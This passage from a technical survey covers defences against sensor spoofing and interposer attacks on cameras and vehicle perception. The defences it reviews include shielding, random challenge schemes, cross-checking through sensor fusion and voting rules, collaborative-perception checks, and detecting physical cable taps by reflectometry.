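The microphone figures are relative sound levels. In another test, a loudspeaker played a question asking Google Assistant for the time while the team injected false signals. The assistant could not recognise the question in the disturbed recording, but it could after the correction. Correcting the signal is an advantage over the other detectors because the device can keep working during an attack.

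The correction fails when a strong signal drives either circuit to its limit, because the output no longer reflects the size of the error, but the system can still raise an alarm. Detection was unreliable at frequencies that barely affected the load cell, probably because the team built both circuits by hand and they did not match exactly. Tu and colleagues expect a better match if a manufacturer puts both circuits in one package.

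This design suits a pressure sensor with a single output much better than a camera with millions of pixels. Köhler and colleagues estimate that a duplicate image sensor would double the size and almost certainly the price, and might still not respond to the same frequencies as the original. Zhang and colleagues add that even minor differences in wiring or filtering could cause false alarms or missed attacks.

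Covered pixels avoid most of these problems because they are in effect a small duplicate sensor that the manufacturer has already built into the same chip, with the same power supply and nearly identical circuits. They are less useful for correcting the picture. The interference in the experiment produced scattered bright spots, so the error in a covered pixel reveals little about the error in any one picture pixel.

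### Shielding and filtering

Shielding and filtering can weaken interference before it affects the sensor. Electronic products must already meet electromagnetic compatibility rules, but the tests focus on accidental interference. Jiang, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Cyber-physical Systems Under Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks*, reviewed more than 80 studies and concluded that devices with these protections remain vulnerable to deliberate signals. They also warn of a false sense of security, because many proposed defences lack a theoretical basis, experimental validation or use in real products.

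A shield is a layer of conducting material around the circuit. In the 2013 research, a conductive coating on a webcam weakened the interference reaching its microphone by more than 40 decibels, even with large gaps for the lens and buttons. An attacker would need 10,000 times as much power for the same effect. Because the required power grows with the square of the distance, an attacker with the same equipment would have to be about 100 times closer. The shield could therefore stop an attacker across the street, but not necessarily one who can attach a transmitter to the camera.

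Ren and colleagues added metal plates, conductive fibre, sponge and tin foil to CCD cameras that already had metal cases. Metal plates weakened the injected picture most and sponge least, but none removed it completely.

A camera is especially difficult to shield because light has to get in. Köhler and colleagues note that a fine metal mesh in front of the sensor lowers the picture quality and gives only limited protection. A tight enclosure also traps heat, which makes the sensor noisier. Adding a shield to an existing camera is expensive and sometimes impossible. The cable and circuit board don't need to let light through, so a manufacturer can shield them more easily in a new design.

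A low-pass filter blocks signals above a chosen frequency. Ren and colleagues recommend placing one just before a CCD camera's analogue-to-digital converter, because the attack signal usually has a higher frequency than the stream of pixels. They say cameras rarely have one. In a CMOS sensor, the converter is usually on the same chip as the pixels, so only the chip's designer could add the filter.

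Filtering is less useful on the CSI-2 cable because the image data travel at very high frequencies, so a filter that blocked the interference could also block the data. The cable relies on its paired wires instead. In a 2013 test on a pacemaker lead, paired conductors weakened an injected signal by 30 decibels, a factor of 1,000 in power. But the cameras that Jiang and colleagues attacked by radio still lost lines of the image, so paired wires are not a sufficient defence on their own.

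## Random challenges to the sensor

A false sensor can imitate covered pixels because their normal values hardly change from frame to frame. A random challenge makes the correct output unpredictable. The processor secretly picks a change to the sensor's operation, such as a new frame size or a brief shutdown, orders the sensor to make it, and checks that the change appears in the data. An old recording fails this check because it reflects the settings in use when it was made.

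A challenge, unlike an authentication tag, needs no key in the sensor, so it works with any camera that accepts commands, including many that people already own. Its security depends on whether the attacker can learn the secret setting in time to copy it.

Suppose the processor chooses each frame's setting independently from *k* equally likely options, and nothing reveals the choice. An attacker who has to guess gets *n* false frames in a row past the check with probability

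Pr(pass) = k⁻ⁿ

If each frame uses one of eight settings chosen at random, an attacker has about a one in a billion chance of guessing the right settings for ten false frames, or half a second of video at 20 frames per second. Real designs provide less protection because cameras respond late and settings leak.

### Changing the width of every frame

Peri and Wool, who inserted false stop signs into a test car's Ethernet video, developed the width-varying defence to stop such attacks. A unit on the car's network asks the camera for a randomly chosen width for each frame. With *b* random bits per frame, the possible widths are

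W = W_max − 2m, where m = 0, 1, …, 2ᵇ − 1

Their camera's full width is 1,936 pixels, so two random bits select a width of 1,936, 1,934, 1,932 or 1,930. The widths differ in steps of two pixels because the Bayer pattern repeats every two pixels. The unit generates its random bits with RC4, an old cipher, and a new product should use a modern one instead.

An attacker who replaces the whole frame with a prepared picture must state a width in the first packet, and the unit flags the frame if that width is wrong.

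As with the passive protocol checks, pasting a sign into part of a frame raises no alarm, but the sign is distorted if the attacker prepared it for the wrong row width. The packets carry the pixels as one stream, which the receiver cuts into rows of the stated width. If the attacker prepared the sign for rows two pixels longer, each row of the sign starts two pixels further right than the one above. The bottom of a sign 135 rows tall ends up about 270 pixels too far right.

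The colours can also change, as they do after a lost line, because pixels that spill over the end of a row land in positions that belong to different colour filters, which can turn the stop sign green.

### Results in the test car

Peri and Wool recorded 26,232 frames in 1.46 hours of driving, by day and night, in the city and on highways. They carried out full-frame attacks while the car was driving. They later pasted images of 204 real stop signs from a public collection into the recordings and ran a sign detector on the result.

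The camera sometimes applied a new width one frame late, so the unit accepted either of the last two widths it had requested. This gives a false full frame two chances to match. The predicted share of false frames that the unit flags is

Pr(flagged) = (1 − 1/2ᵇ)²

| Random bits per frame | Possible widths | Predicted share flagged | Measured share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 25% | 17% |
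| 2 | 4 | 56% | 43% |
| 3 | 8 | 77% | 73% |

Peri and Wool write that the measurements closely match the prediction, but the unit did noticeably worse with one or two bits, and they do not explain why.

With three bits, the longest full-frame attack without an alarm lasted 0.2 seconds, and a run that long had a probability of about 0.2%. Pasted signs remained recognisable for at most 0.15 seconds. Most of the signs that stayed recognisable despite a wrong width were only two pixels off, the error that distorts a sign least. Stopping the car takes at least 2.58 seconds, much longer than either of these times.

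The reported times are uncertain, partly because the camera ran at 5 frames per second and Peri and Wool converted the results to 20. Four frames in a row lasted 0.8 seconds in the car, but the paper reports them as 0.2 seconds. The conversion assumes that a camera running four times as fast would still apply each new width within one frame. If applying a width still took up to a fifth of a second, the unit would have to accept five widths and would flag only about half of the false frames. The three-bit test also included only 1,040 false full frames, too few to find the longest run an attacker might achieve in a day.

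Peri and Wool also calculate that an attacker would need about 15 million years, on average, to get 52 false frames in a row through, even with one bit per frame. That figure assumes each false frame passes with probability 1/2, which is correct for pasted signs. Full frames pass with probability 3/4, and their successes cluster because one matching width counts for two frames. Allowing for both effects cuts the average wait to about five hours with one bit per frame, though it is still about two trillion years with three.

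During those five hours, the unit would flag more than 80,000 frames, so a car that reacts to alarms would be safe. A designer who wants to ignore isolated alarms should use three bits.

### Attackers who can see the width

Peri and Wool assume that the attacker can't read the commands to the camera and has no time to capture and alter the current frame. They acknowledge that an attacker who can read the commands could prepare a version of the false sign for each width and send the one that fits. With three bits, that takes only eight versions.

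Encrypting the commands would not solve the problem, because the camera sends the width in its first packet. A full frame takes about 19 milliseconds to cross a gigabit network, so an attacker putting a sign halfway down the picture has about 9 milliseconds to read the width and choose the right version. Peri and Wool did not test this attack.

A fast interposer on the cable can let the command through, wait for the real camera to respond with the right width, and change the pixels as they pass. It doesn't need prepared versions, or even the ability to read the command. Any challenge has the same weakness if its answer is visible in the data and the attacker can edit those data in time. Authentication tags on the video would detect the edit, but they don't need a challenge to do so.

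An encrypted control channel helps if the attacker has replaced the real camera with a false one. The false camera can't read the requested width, so it has to guess. But a camera that can decrypt commands already has a key, and its designer could use that key for authentication tags instead.

The width-varying defence also works poorly on CSI-2, where each image line travels in its own packet. A patch written at a fixed distance from the start of every line stays upright at any image width. The Ritsumeikan device, which overwrites part of the real sensor's output, would therefore pass the width check with its patch intact.

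Random changes to exposure or gain might work better against that device, because the genuine pixels would become brighter or darker while the false ones stayed the same. Peri and Wool suggest these settings for future work but note that they are harder to verify than a width. The scene's brightness also changes, and the processor would have to compare small areas of the picture to find a patch of false pixels.

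A related test for identity checks uses strange requests instead of secret ones. In *Virtual camera detection*, an app asks the camera for frame heights from 11 to 10,001 pixels and for rates from 1 to 200 frames per second. It then compares the requested, reported and actual values, and measures the response time. Some virtual cameras report a change they have not made. Real cameras also respond differently depending on the browser, operating system and driver, so an odd response suggests a virtual camera but does not prove it. Because the list of requests is fixed, the maker of a virtual camera could also program it to respond normally.

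### Switching off the emitter

Researchers first developed random challenges for active sensors, such as radar, ultrasonic rangefinders and some wheel-speed sensors, which send out energy and measure what comes back. In *Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors* (2016), Shoukry, Martin and colleagues extended PyCRA, a defence they had introduced a year earlier.

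PyCRA switches the sensor's emitter off at random moments. The receiver should then detect nothing, so any remaining signal must come from somewhere else. An attacker can try to stop transmitting as soon as the emitter switches off, but electronic hardware takes time to react, and PyCRA looks for the false signal during that short delay.

Shoukry and colleagues tested the method on magnetic wheel-speed sensors. They also simulated a car braking on ice, and a false speed from one wheel made the car skid off the road. To slow the attacker's reaction further, they added a "confusion phase", during which the emitter's signal is so weak that the attacker has trouble telling when it stops. They assume that nobody can reach the sensor's hardware, so PyCRA does not address interposers.

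*Sampling Race* (Shin, Son and colleagues, 2016) showed that an attacker can react to a random challenge fast enough to escape detection. A digital sensor measures only at intervals and does not record what happens between them. If the attacker notices the emitter switching off and stops before the next measurement, the sensor detects nothing wrong.

They demonstrated this on a commercial infusion pump, which counts drops of medicine with an infrared beam. They used an Arduino, a cheap hobbyist computer, with an infrared light, a light detector and a simple comparison circuit. According to the summary in KAIST's *Sampling Race*, the attacker's delay could be as short as 2.8 microseconds. The original PyCRA design took a measurement every 5 microseconds.

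A sensor that took more than about 357,000 measurements a second would defeat that attacker. But attackers can buy faster parts too, and they need to upgrade only one device, while a manufacturer would have to upgrade every sensor it sells. Shin and colleagues concluded that no robust defence existed for active sensors in general.

### Switching off the sensor itself

A camera normally has no emitter, so PyCRA does not apply to it. In 2020, Youqian Zhang and Kasper Rasmussen published an alternative that also works for sensors that only receive. The processor secretly switches the sensor's power on and off, and any signal that appears on the wire while the sensor is off must be interference. *Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Embedded Systems* (Zhang, 2022) explains the method in detail.

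The processor divides each measurement into *n* short cycles and draws a random bit for each. A 1 means that the sensor is off and then on, and a 0 means on and then off. For a quantity that barely changes during the measurement, such as room temperature, the processor checks two things:

- Every "off" sample is zero, apart from normal noise.
- All the "on" samples are equal, apart from normal noise.

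To change the reading unnoticed, the attacker must alter every "on" sample by the same amount and leave every "off" sample alone. This requires guessing all n bits, which succeeds with probability 2⁻ⁿ.

Faster sampling does not help the attacker here, because Zhang assumes that the attacker already knows exactly when each cycle starts and ends. Only the order of on and off is secret. A transmitter some distance away has no obvious way to detect that order, but an interposer on the sensor's wire can detect it by measuring the voltage. This scheme therefore also stops only attackers without access to the wire.

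Zhang tested the method on a temperature sensor and a microphone, with four bits per measurement. A radio signal from an antenna 1 centimetre away raised the temperature reading from 24.9 to 37.9 °C. With the defence running, the processor detected a continuous signal in all 100 measurements. Zhang then used the recorded data to simulate an attacker who guesses each bit at random. The processor caught 93 of 100 attempts, close to the predicted 15 in 16.

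The processor also detected every attack on the microphone and raised no false alarms in 100 measurements without an attack. Switching the microphone on and off did not reduce the quality of the recovered sound. But sound changes quickly, so unequal "on" samples no longer reveal an attack. An attacker who alters only one sample has a 50% chance of escaping detection, though this would produce at most a brief click. The processor also has to sample at least twice as fast as it otherwise would.

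Random timing can protect a sensor even if nobody checks the response. A loud tone can shake an accelerometer, and regular sampling can turn that vibration into a steady false reading. Trippel, Weisse and colleagues propose sampling at slightly irregular times, which turns the false reading into noise that software can average out.

For a camera, the nearest equivalent to switching the sensor off is an exposure so short that the frame is almost black. Any remaining bright pattern would then be suspicious. Zhang mentions that a later study of image sensors adapted the method. However, Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2026 that earlier detection methods were not designed for image sensors and often needed extra hardware. Their own method uses covered pixels, which are in effect always switched off, so it can check every frame without losing any. An attacker can't plan around a random dark frame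 as they might around covered pixels, whose position is fixed.

### Challenges in the scene

A defender can also test a camera by changing what it sees. In *Using Visual Challenges to Verify the Integrity of Security Cameras*, Valente and Cárdenas placed a screen in view of a surveillance camera. A trusted computer showed a random string on the screen, as text or a QR code, and checked that the same string appeared in the video.

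A light that switches on and off would be simpler but too easy to fake, because the attacker needs only one recorded frame with the light on and one with it off. A string of 50 random characters has too many possible values to record in advance. The computer has to change the string every few seconds, or an attacker could freeze the picture as soon as a new string appeared.

If the computer reads a wrong string from a QR code, it raises an alarm at once. If it cannot read the code, it waits for several failures in a row, because poor light or a person walking past could be the cause. Text is often partly readable, so for text the computer keeps a running score:

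S_new = max(0, S_old + ε − δ)

Here *ε* measures how much the text differs from the correct string, and *δ* is slightly more than the normal reading error. The effect of occasional mistakes on the score fades, but a steady mismatch raises the score until it triggers an alarm.

This method works with existing cameras and detects old footage even if the attacker has stolen the camera's keys. It also reveals when someone has turned the camera away, which an authentication tag would not. But the string proves only that the part of the picture showing the screen is live, so an interposer could leave that part alone and replace everything else. One of the attackers Valente and Cárdenas consider puts the correct code on top of forged video.

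The response to a change in the whole room's lighting would be harder to fake, because every surface and shadow should change. *A Dual-Stream Challenge-Response Protocol for Ocular Liveness Verification* (2026) applies this idea to eyes in identity checks. The system randomly varies the position and brightness of a light and measures how the person's gaze and pupils follow. A recording shows responses to an old pattern, and a deepfake generated live responds late. A mechanical eye may be fast enough, but it lacks the small, spontaneous movements of a living pupil. But the time limit has to allow for slow human reactions, so it will catch fewer deepfakes as the software gets faster.

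A server can also challenge a motorized camera by ordering a particular movement and checking that the video shows it, as in the system Janssen (2021) examined. In a robot or drone, the controller could add tiny random movements to its normal commands and look for them in the sensor data, which control engineers call dynamic watermarking. Movement challenges wouldn't stop an interposer that edits live video, because the background would still move correctly.

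### The cost of challenges

The width-varying defence reduces image quality only slightly. With three bits, the camera drops at most 14 of its 1,936 columns, or 0.7% of the picture. Changing the width could be more disruptive on other cameras, because the receiver and image signal processor (ISP) are often set up for one frame size, and some cameras have to stop and restart the video to change it.

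Dark frames are more disruptive because the model can't use them. Suppose a camera running at 30 frames per second makes one frame in 30 dark, chosen at random. A continuous attack lasting 2.6 seconds would fall entirely between dark frames about 7% of the time. Making one frame in ten dark would reduce that to about 1 in 3,700, but the model would lose a tenth of its frames, and a car at 100 km/h travels almost a metre during each one.

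In a vehicle, the work needed for safety certification is the hardest to estimate. The manufacturer has to show that the model works at every setting a challenge may use, and that a lost command or a fault in the challenge unit cannot leave the car without a usable image. It also has to measure the false alarm rate in normal driving, which Peri and Wool do not report for the width check.

Peri and Wool argue that their defence is much simpler than an authenticated connection because a manufacturer could add it to a car without changing the camera or the driver-assistance software. That is a good reason to use it in older cars with network cameras. In a new car, the effort of certifying camera settings that change constantly would be better put into authentication tags, which also detect a fast interposer.

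## Cross-checking several sensors

An interposer on one camera's cable can forge that camera's pictures, but it cannot change what a radar or a second camera records. The processor can therefore compare sensors that observe the same thing and look for disagreement. This check needs no key, and it can also expose false data from a disturbed circuit or a counterfeit sensor.

Redundant sensors protect against an attack only if the attacker controls fewer sensors than the comparison rule tolerates and the sensors do not share the weakness that the attacker exploits.

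### Combining distance readings

With two sensors, the processor can detect a conflict but not resolve it. If one sensor puts an obstacle at 40 metres and the other at 10, at least one is wrong, but the readings don't show which.

A third sensor makes a majority possible. Keith Marzullo published an exact rule for combining the readings in 1990, known as interval fusion. Each sensor reports an interval that contains the true value if the sensor is working properly. If at most *f* of the *n* sensors are faulty, the processor takes the smallest interval that contains every point covered by at least *n* − *f* of the reported intervals.

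Suppose three sensors measure the distance to an obstacle and one may give a false reading, so *n* = 3 and *f* = 1. The two genuine readings are 38–42 m and 40–43 m.

| False third reading | Points that at least two readings cover | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10–12 m | 40–42 m | 40–42 m |
| 42.5–45 m | 40–42 m and 42.5–43 m | 40–43 m |
| 41.5–44 m | 40–43 m | 40–43 m |

The rule discards the crude forgery. The subtler ones pass and move the midpoint of the result from 41 to 41.5 metres. The last forgery overlaps both genuine readings, so the processor detects nothing wrong.

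The result always contains the true value, because all the genuine readings contain it. If *n* is greater than 2*f*, the result also never extends beyond the genuine readings, because any point that *n* − *f* readings cover lies in at least *n* − 2*f* genuine ones. In this example, the result stays between 38 and 43 metres whatever the attacker sends. More precise sensors would narrow that range.

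Interval fusion requires the designer to know how wrong a working sensor can be, but *A Secure Sensor Fusion Framework for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2021) describes a method that does not. With *q* of *N* sensors under attack, the processor averages the readings in each group of *N* − *q* sensors and chooses the group whose readings are closest to their average. If the genuine readings are 41 and 41.5 metres and the false one is 11, the processor picks the genuine pair and gets 41.25. Like interval fusion, this method rejects large false readings but can accept small ones. If the false reading is 41.9, it is closer to 41.5 than 41 is, so the processor picks 41.5 and 41.9 and gets 41.7.

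### Recovering position and speed

A device can also compare sensors that measure different things, if it knows how those things are related. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, worked out how many attacked sensors such a system can tolerate. They describe it with two equations:

x(t + 1) = A x(t)

y(t) = C x(t) + e(t)

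The state *x* holds the quantities of interest, such as position and speed. *A* predicts the next state, and *C* converts the state into the readings *y*. The attacker adds *e* to the readings, which is zero for sensors that are not attacked and can be any size for the others. An attack on the link counts as an attack on the sensor, so the result also covers interposers.

The processor can recover the system's state with any *q* sensors under attack if and only if the system stays observable no matter which 2*q* sensors are removed. Observable means that the remaining sensors' readings over time determine the state.

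The number is 2*q* and not *q* because the attacker can imitate a different state. Suppose two states give different readings on only 2*q* sensors, divided into two groups of *q*. In the first state, the attacker falsifies group one to match the second state. In the second state, the attacker falsifies group two to match the first. The processor receives the same data in both cases, so no algorithm can tell the two states apart.

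A vehicle that moves along a straight track at constant speed and has three position sensors can tolerate an attack on one of them, because any one sensor gives both position and speed after two measurements. If a wheel-speed sensor replaces one of the position sensors, the system can no longer tolerate even one attack, because the wheel-speed sensor alone cannot give the position. When the two position readings differ by a steady 5 metres, the wheel-speed reading is consistent with both, so it cannot show which one is false.

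No system can correct attacks on half or more of its sensors. Fawzi and colleagues prove that almost all systems, in the mathematical sense, can correct attacks on any smaller number. The vehicle with the wheel-speed sensor is an exception, and many real devices may be too, because their designers choose sensors for different jobs.

The best recovery method looks for the smallest set of attacked sensors that could explain the readings. This search becomes impractical in large networks, so Fawzi and colleagues offer a faster method that may correct fewer attacks. A small device can still run the full search, since with five sensors and two attacks there are only ten pairs to try.

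Their proof assumes exact measurements and an attacker who always controls the same sensors. An interposer soldered to one cable fits the second assumption. Real measurements always contain some noise, however, so the attacker can still make small shifts undetected, as in interval fusion.

### Comparing cameras, lidar and radar

A model that recognises objects has to compare more than single numbers. With two cameras side by side, it can use the fact that a nearby object appears at different places in the two pictures:

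shift in pixels = focal length × distance between cameras / distance to object

If two cameras are half a metre apart and each has a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a stop sign 20 metres away shifts by 25 pixels between their images. If an attacker adds a fake sign to only one camera's data, it will be missing from the other's. An attacker with access to both links has to reproduce the shift and increase it to 50 pixels by the time the car is 10 metres from the sign.

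Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and radar work on different physical principles from a camera. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *The Next Frontier in AV Security*, distinguish two ways of combining them. Late fusion detects objects in each sensor's data separately and then matches the results. A typical rule projects the lidar's box around an object into the camera image and accepts a match if

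area of overlap / area covered by either box > τ

Two 100 × 100 pixel boxes offset by 20 pixels along one axis have an intersection over union of 8,000 / 12,000, or 0.67. Early fusion merges the raw or lightly processed data before detecting objects, so there are no separate detections to compare.

Sensor fusion is designed to make detection more accurate. It is often mistaken for a security check, but a fusion model can combine contradictory data without raising an alarm. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five camera-radar fusion models, altering one sensor's data at a time. The results below are for an object detector called CRN, scored by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1.

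| Change to the data | Score before | Score after | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong blur on the camera | 0.473 | 0.353 | 25% |
| Radar distances wrong by 200% | 0.575 | 0.530 | 8% |
| 50% more radar points, all false | 0.575 | 0.537 | 7% |
| 70% of radar points removed | 0.575 | 0.559 | 3% |

The camera and radar tests have different starting scores, so percentage loss is the fairer comparison. Camera attacks did even more damage to models that estimate distance. One model's average error rose from 2.0 to 10.5 under the same blur, although its radar data were untouched.

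Zhou and colleagues explain that these models depend mainly on the camera. The models often find objects in the picture first and discard radar points that match none of them. This makes them resistant to false radar data, but it also lets an attacker who controls the camera link control most of the system. Blur and random radar points are crude attacks, so the test is weak evidence of how the models would handle a carefully forged object.

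An explicit check would look for objects that only one sensor detects. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) proposes a monitor that compares lidar detections with those from a camera or radar to catch false objects created by mirrors. *DisorientLiDAR* (2025) covers the reverse case, in which black fabric that absorbs infrared light can hide objects from lidar but remains visible to a camera. The proposed check looks for objects in the camera image where the lidar data have few or no points. Neither proposal includes measured error rates.

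A monitor that simply requires sensors to agree can be dangerous. *Seeing is Deceiving* points out that at night, a camera may miss a real obstacle that lidar detects clearly, and such a monitor would discard the obstacle as false. A missing detection should count as evidence against an object only if the sensor could have detected it in the current conditions. At night, a thermal camera would help because it would show only the background temperature at the reported position of a false obstacle.

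### Consistency over time

An object's size and position also have to change plausibly from one frame to the next. With the same focal length, a stop sign 75 centimetres wide measures 25 pixels at 30 metres and 50 pixels at 15 metres, so a car approaching at 15 metres per second should see it double in width over that second. The Ritsumeikan device writes a patch of fixed size at a fixed place, so it would fail this test. An attacker who can estimate the car's speed could enlarge the sign at the right rate.

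Slow changes are harder to catch. Suppose the processor predicts the distance to an object and tolerates an error of 10 centimetres per frame. At 20 frames per second, an attacker who adds 10 centimetres to each frame moves the object by 2 metres in one second and 10 metres in five, without exceeding the limit. Replaying a recording is even simpler, and it passes the check because real video is consistent with itself. The processor needs an independent measurement to detect either attack. For example, if the wheel sensor measures 30 km/h while the video shows the vehicle moving at 50 km/h, one of the two inputs is false.

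The device can also move deliberately to expose disagreement between its sensors. Tian, Li and Zhong (2026), in *Zonotope-Based Active Exposure of Stealthy Deception Attacks in Sensor-Fusion Systems*, simulated a drone with false satellite positions and false lidar data. Their method uses trusted sensors to calculate the range of normal readings, then calculates the range each possible attack could produce. An attack can stay hidden while the ranges overlap, so the method adds small control commands to push them apart. Once they no longer overlap, detection is guaranteed, provided that some sensors are secure from the start and noise stays within known limits.

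### Creating an object and hiding one

An attacker may want a car to brake for an obstacle that isn't there or to hit a real one. A voting rule that makes one of these attacks harder makes the other easier.

Suppose a car has *n* obstacle sensors and reacts if at least *k* of them detect an obstacle. An attacker has to control *k* sensors to fake an obstacle, and *n* − *k* + 1 to hide a real one that all *n* would otherwise detect. These two numbers always add up to *n* + 1, so raising *k* makes obstacles harder to fake but easier to hide, and lowering it does the reverse.

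The table shows the choice for three sensors. The error rates are based on the assumption that each sensor independently reports a false obstacle 1% of the time and misses a real one 5% of the time.

| Sensors that must agree | Sensors needed to create an object | Sensors needed to hide one | False obstacles without an attack | Missed obstacles without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 1 | 3 | 3.0% | 0.01% |
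| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.03% | 0.7% |
| 3 of 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.0001% | 14% |

A carmaker worried about collisions has good reason to choose the first row, and Peri and Wool base an objection to sensor fusion on this choice. Citing a 2020 demonstration by Nassi and colleagues, they write that many vehicles follow a "safety first" principle and respond to a confident detection from even a single sensor. The attacker they describe therefore only needs to make one camera detect a false stop sign, whatever the other sensors record.

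If a vehicle brakes whenever any one sensor reports an obstacle, adding sensors can make false braking easier. A fourth sensor makes it harder to hide an obstacle, because the attacker has to control all four, but it also gives an attacker who wants to fake an obstacle another cable to tamper with.

The objection is strongest for signs and traffic lights. Lidar might detect that there is no post at the roadside, but neither lidar nor radar can detect whether a light is red. Only another camera, a map or a message from the traffic light itself could contradict the forgery. Lidar and radar are much more useful for detecting a false pedestrian in the middle of the road.

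A two-of-three rule would block Peri and Wool's attacker but would miss more real obstacles, so most carmakers would rightly reject it. But they could use different rules for different decisions, so that the car slows down when any one sensor detects an obstacle and also records the disagreement as a possible attack. Braking also carries a risk, since a car that stops suddenly can be hit from behind.

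### Attacks on camera and lidar together

Khan, Islam and Hasan reviewed 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception. Only 7 of the studies attacked systems that combine sensors, and several of those interfered with just one sensor. The reviewers also found that researchers who demonstrate an attack on a single sensor often recommend combining sensors as the remedy without testing it.

The best-known counterexample to cross-checking needs no access to the hardware. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) changed the shape of ordinary objects, such as a traffic cone, until neither sensor's software recognised them. Shape affects both sensors, whereas stickers affect only the camera image and laser pulses mainly affect the lidar. They assumed that the attacker had full knowledge of the target's software.

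| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Three types of object, 100 recorded driving scenes each | More than 90% went undetected |
| Same objects against a different fusion algorithm | About 75% |
| Printed object in front of a real lidar | Undetected in 107 of 108 frames |
| Miniature scene with camera and lidar, 20 positions | Undetected in 85% to 90% |
| Simulated car approaching the cone, 100 runs | 100 collisions, against none with a normal cone |

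Adding radar to a camera and lidar does not necessarily stop an attacker from fooling all the sensors at once. In *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2024) used two small objects to hide a vehicle from all three sensors on a test car simultaneously.

These objects are really there, so every sensor and link works correctly and authentication tags stay valid. An attacker on the links has more freedom. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (Khan and Hasan, 2026) simulated the result of such an attack by pasting a picture of a car or pedestrian into the image and a matching cluster of points into the lidar data, so that a false object appeared 20 to 40 metres ahead. The detector accepted the object in 342 of 400 scenes (85.5%).

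That figure is weaker evidence against fusion than it appears, because the false points alone might have been enough to produce it. The detector, PointPillars, was designed to find objects in lidar points, and they report no test in which they added the points without the picture.

A roadside attacker with an infrared projector and a lidar spoofer would have to aim both at a moving car. Khan, Islam and Hasan estimate that the two signals must coincide within 10 to 50 milliseconds. Interposers on both sensors' cables would avoid the problems of aim, sunlight and distance, and could take the timing from the data passing through them. The attacker would still need to know the sensors' relative positions, but the car's owner can measure those.

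### Data from other vehicles

Connected vehicles can share what their sensors detect, so a car can learn what is round a corner and check its own readings against those of other vehicles. Sharing also lets one compromised vehicle send false data to all the others.

*On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes a check in which vehicles exchange maps of free and occupied areas. An object reported in an area that another vehicle observes to be free may be invented, while an occupied area with no reported object suggests that someone has removed one from the reports. According to the paper, the check detected 91.5% of attacks in simulation, with a false alarm rate of 3%.

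Zhang and Mao note that the check is limited by measurement noise and can't help if no honest vehicle can see the area. The second limit is serious because a car needs shared data most where its own view is blocked.

Cross-checking can also miss small changes. Zhang, Zhang and Mao (2026) shifted the positions of shared objects too little to trigger detection but enough to cause unsafe driving. Cruder attacks produce many false objects and are easy to catch, as Lin, Pan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pretend Benign*. Wang, Muller and colleagues write in *From Threat to Trust* that earlier defences detect invented objects, but that attacks that hide real objects remain a serious threat.

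Defenders have responded by checking messages over time as well as against each other. *GCP* (Tao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) does this because checks at a single moment miss subtle changes. *Learning Mutual View Information Graph for Adaptive Adversarial Collaborative Perception* (2026), by the same group, shows how an attacker can choose the timing and target area of an attack to get past checks that compare shared detections with a car's own.

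The false data may also start on a camera cable. *CIAK-CP* (Calipari, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) studies the injection of a false camera feed into collaborative perception. A digital signature on the vehicle's messages would not expose this attack, because the vehicle that sends them is genuine. Its owner may not know that there is an interposer on the camera cable.

### Shared cables, clocks and power supplies

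All these rules depend on the number of sensors, but an attacker can compromise every sensor that shares a link from a single point of access. Suppose a car has three cameras that send their data through one hub, and a radar with its own connection. An attacker who places an interposer between the hub and the processor controls the data from three of the four sensors, which is enough to win any majority vote. For security purposes, the three cameras count as one sensor, so the car has only two sensors.

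Power and ground wiring can link sensors in the same way, as the *PowerRadio* attack showed. Identical cameras are also likely to be sensitive to the same radio frequencies, so one transmitter might affect them all. This similarity is useful in a duplicate circuit inside one sensor, but it is a weakness in a second camera meant to provide an independent view.

The sensors also need a common clock, because the processor has to compare measurements from the same moment. A car at 100 km/h travels 5.6 metres in 200 milliseconds. An attacker who delays one sensor's timestamps by 200 milliseconds can therefore make two working sensors disagree about where an obstacle is. The processor may then raise a false alarm or, worse, rely on the wrong sensor. Time signals need authentication as much as the images do.

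Separate cables, power supplies and manufacturers make it harder to attack several sensors at once, but they add cost and weight. The data also usually still end up in one processor, and malware that can write to that processor's memory can change every sensor's data after they arrive and make them agree.

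## Detecting physical tampering with the link and the enclosure

Even an attacker who forges every sensor's data convincingly usually has to add hardware to do it. Fitting an interposer means opening the housing and cutting into the cable or soldering something to it. Whatever data the attacker sends, a device can look for these physical changes by measuring the cable, the power wiring on the circuit board or the space inside the case.

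### Echoes from a tap

A signal travels along a wire as a series of voltage steps. The wire's impedance is the ratio of voltage to current in such a step, and it depends on the wire's shape and the materials around it. Where the impedance changes from *Z₀* to *Z*, part of the step travels back as an echo:

echo / original = (Z − Z₀) / (Z + Z₀)

Time-domain reflectometry measures these echoes and uses their delay to locate the change. Signals travel at about 15 centimetres per nanosecond on a circuit board, so for a tap 5 centimetres from the detector,

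delay = 2 × 5 cm / (15 cm/ns) ≈ 0.67 ns

Many wires on circuit boards have an impedance of 50 ohms. Soldering a second 50-ohm wire to one of them halves the impedance at that point and reflects a third of the signal. A 1,000-ohm probe lowers the impedance only to 47.6 ohms and reflects 2.4%, so a careful attacker can leave a much weaker reflection.

An interposer that splits the link is a bigger change. *SentryBus* (2026) describes a test in which the processor took about 50 readings a second over an I2C bus, while the interposer polled the real sensor about 170 times a second on a separate wire. A test pulse from the processor would stop at such an interposer before reaching the sensor.

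*CAN Radar* (2019) used reflectometry to detect an unauthorised device on a real vehicle's CAN network, which connects the car's control units. Listening to the normal signals without sending a test pulse is simpler but less sensitive to taps. *Hardware Fingerprinting for the ARINC 429 Avionic Bus* (2020) describes how to recognise transmitters on an aircraft data bus by small differences in their signals, even when two are the same model. But adding a receiver made no significant difference to the signal. Listening might therefore expose a false sensor but miss a tap that only reads the data.

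### A reflectometer inside the chip

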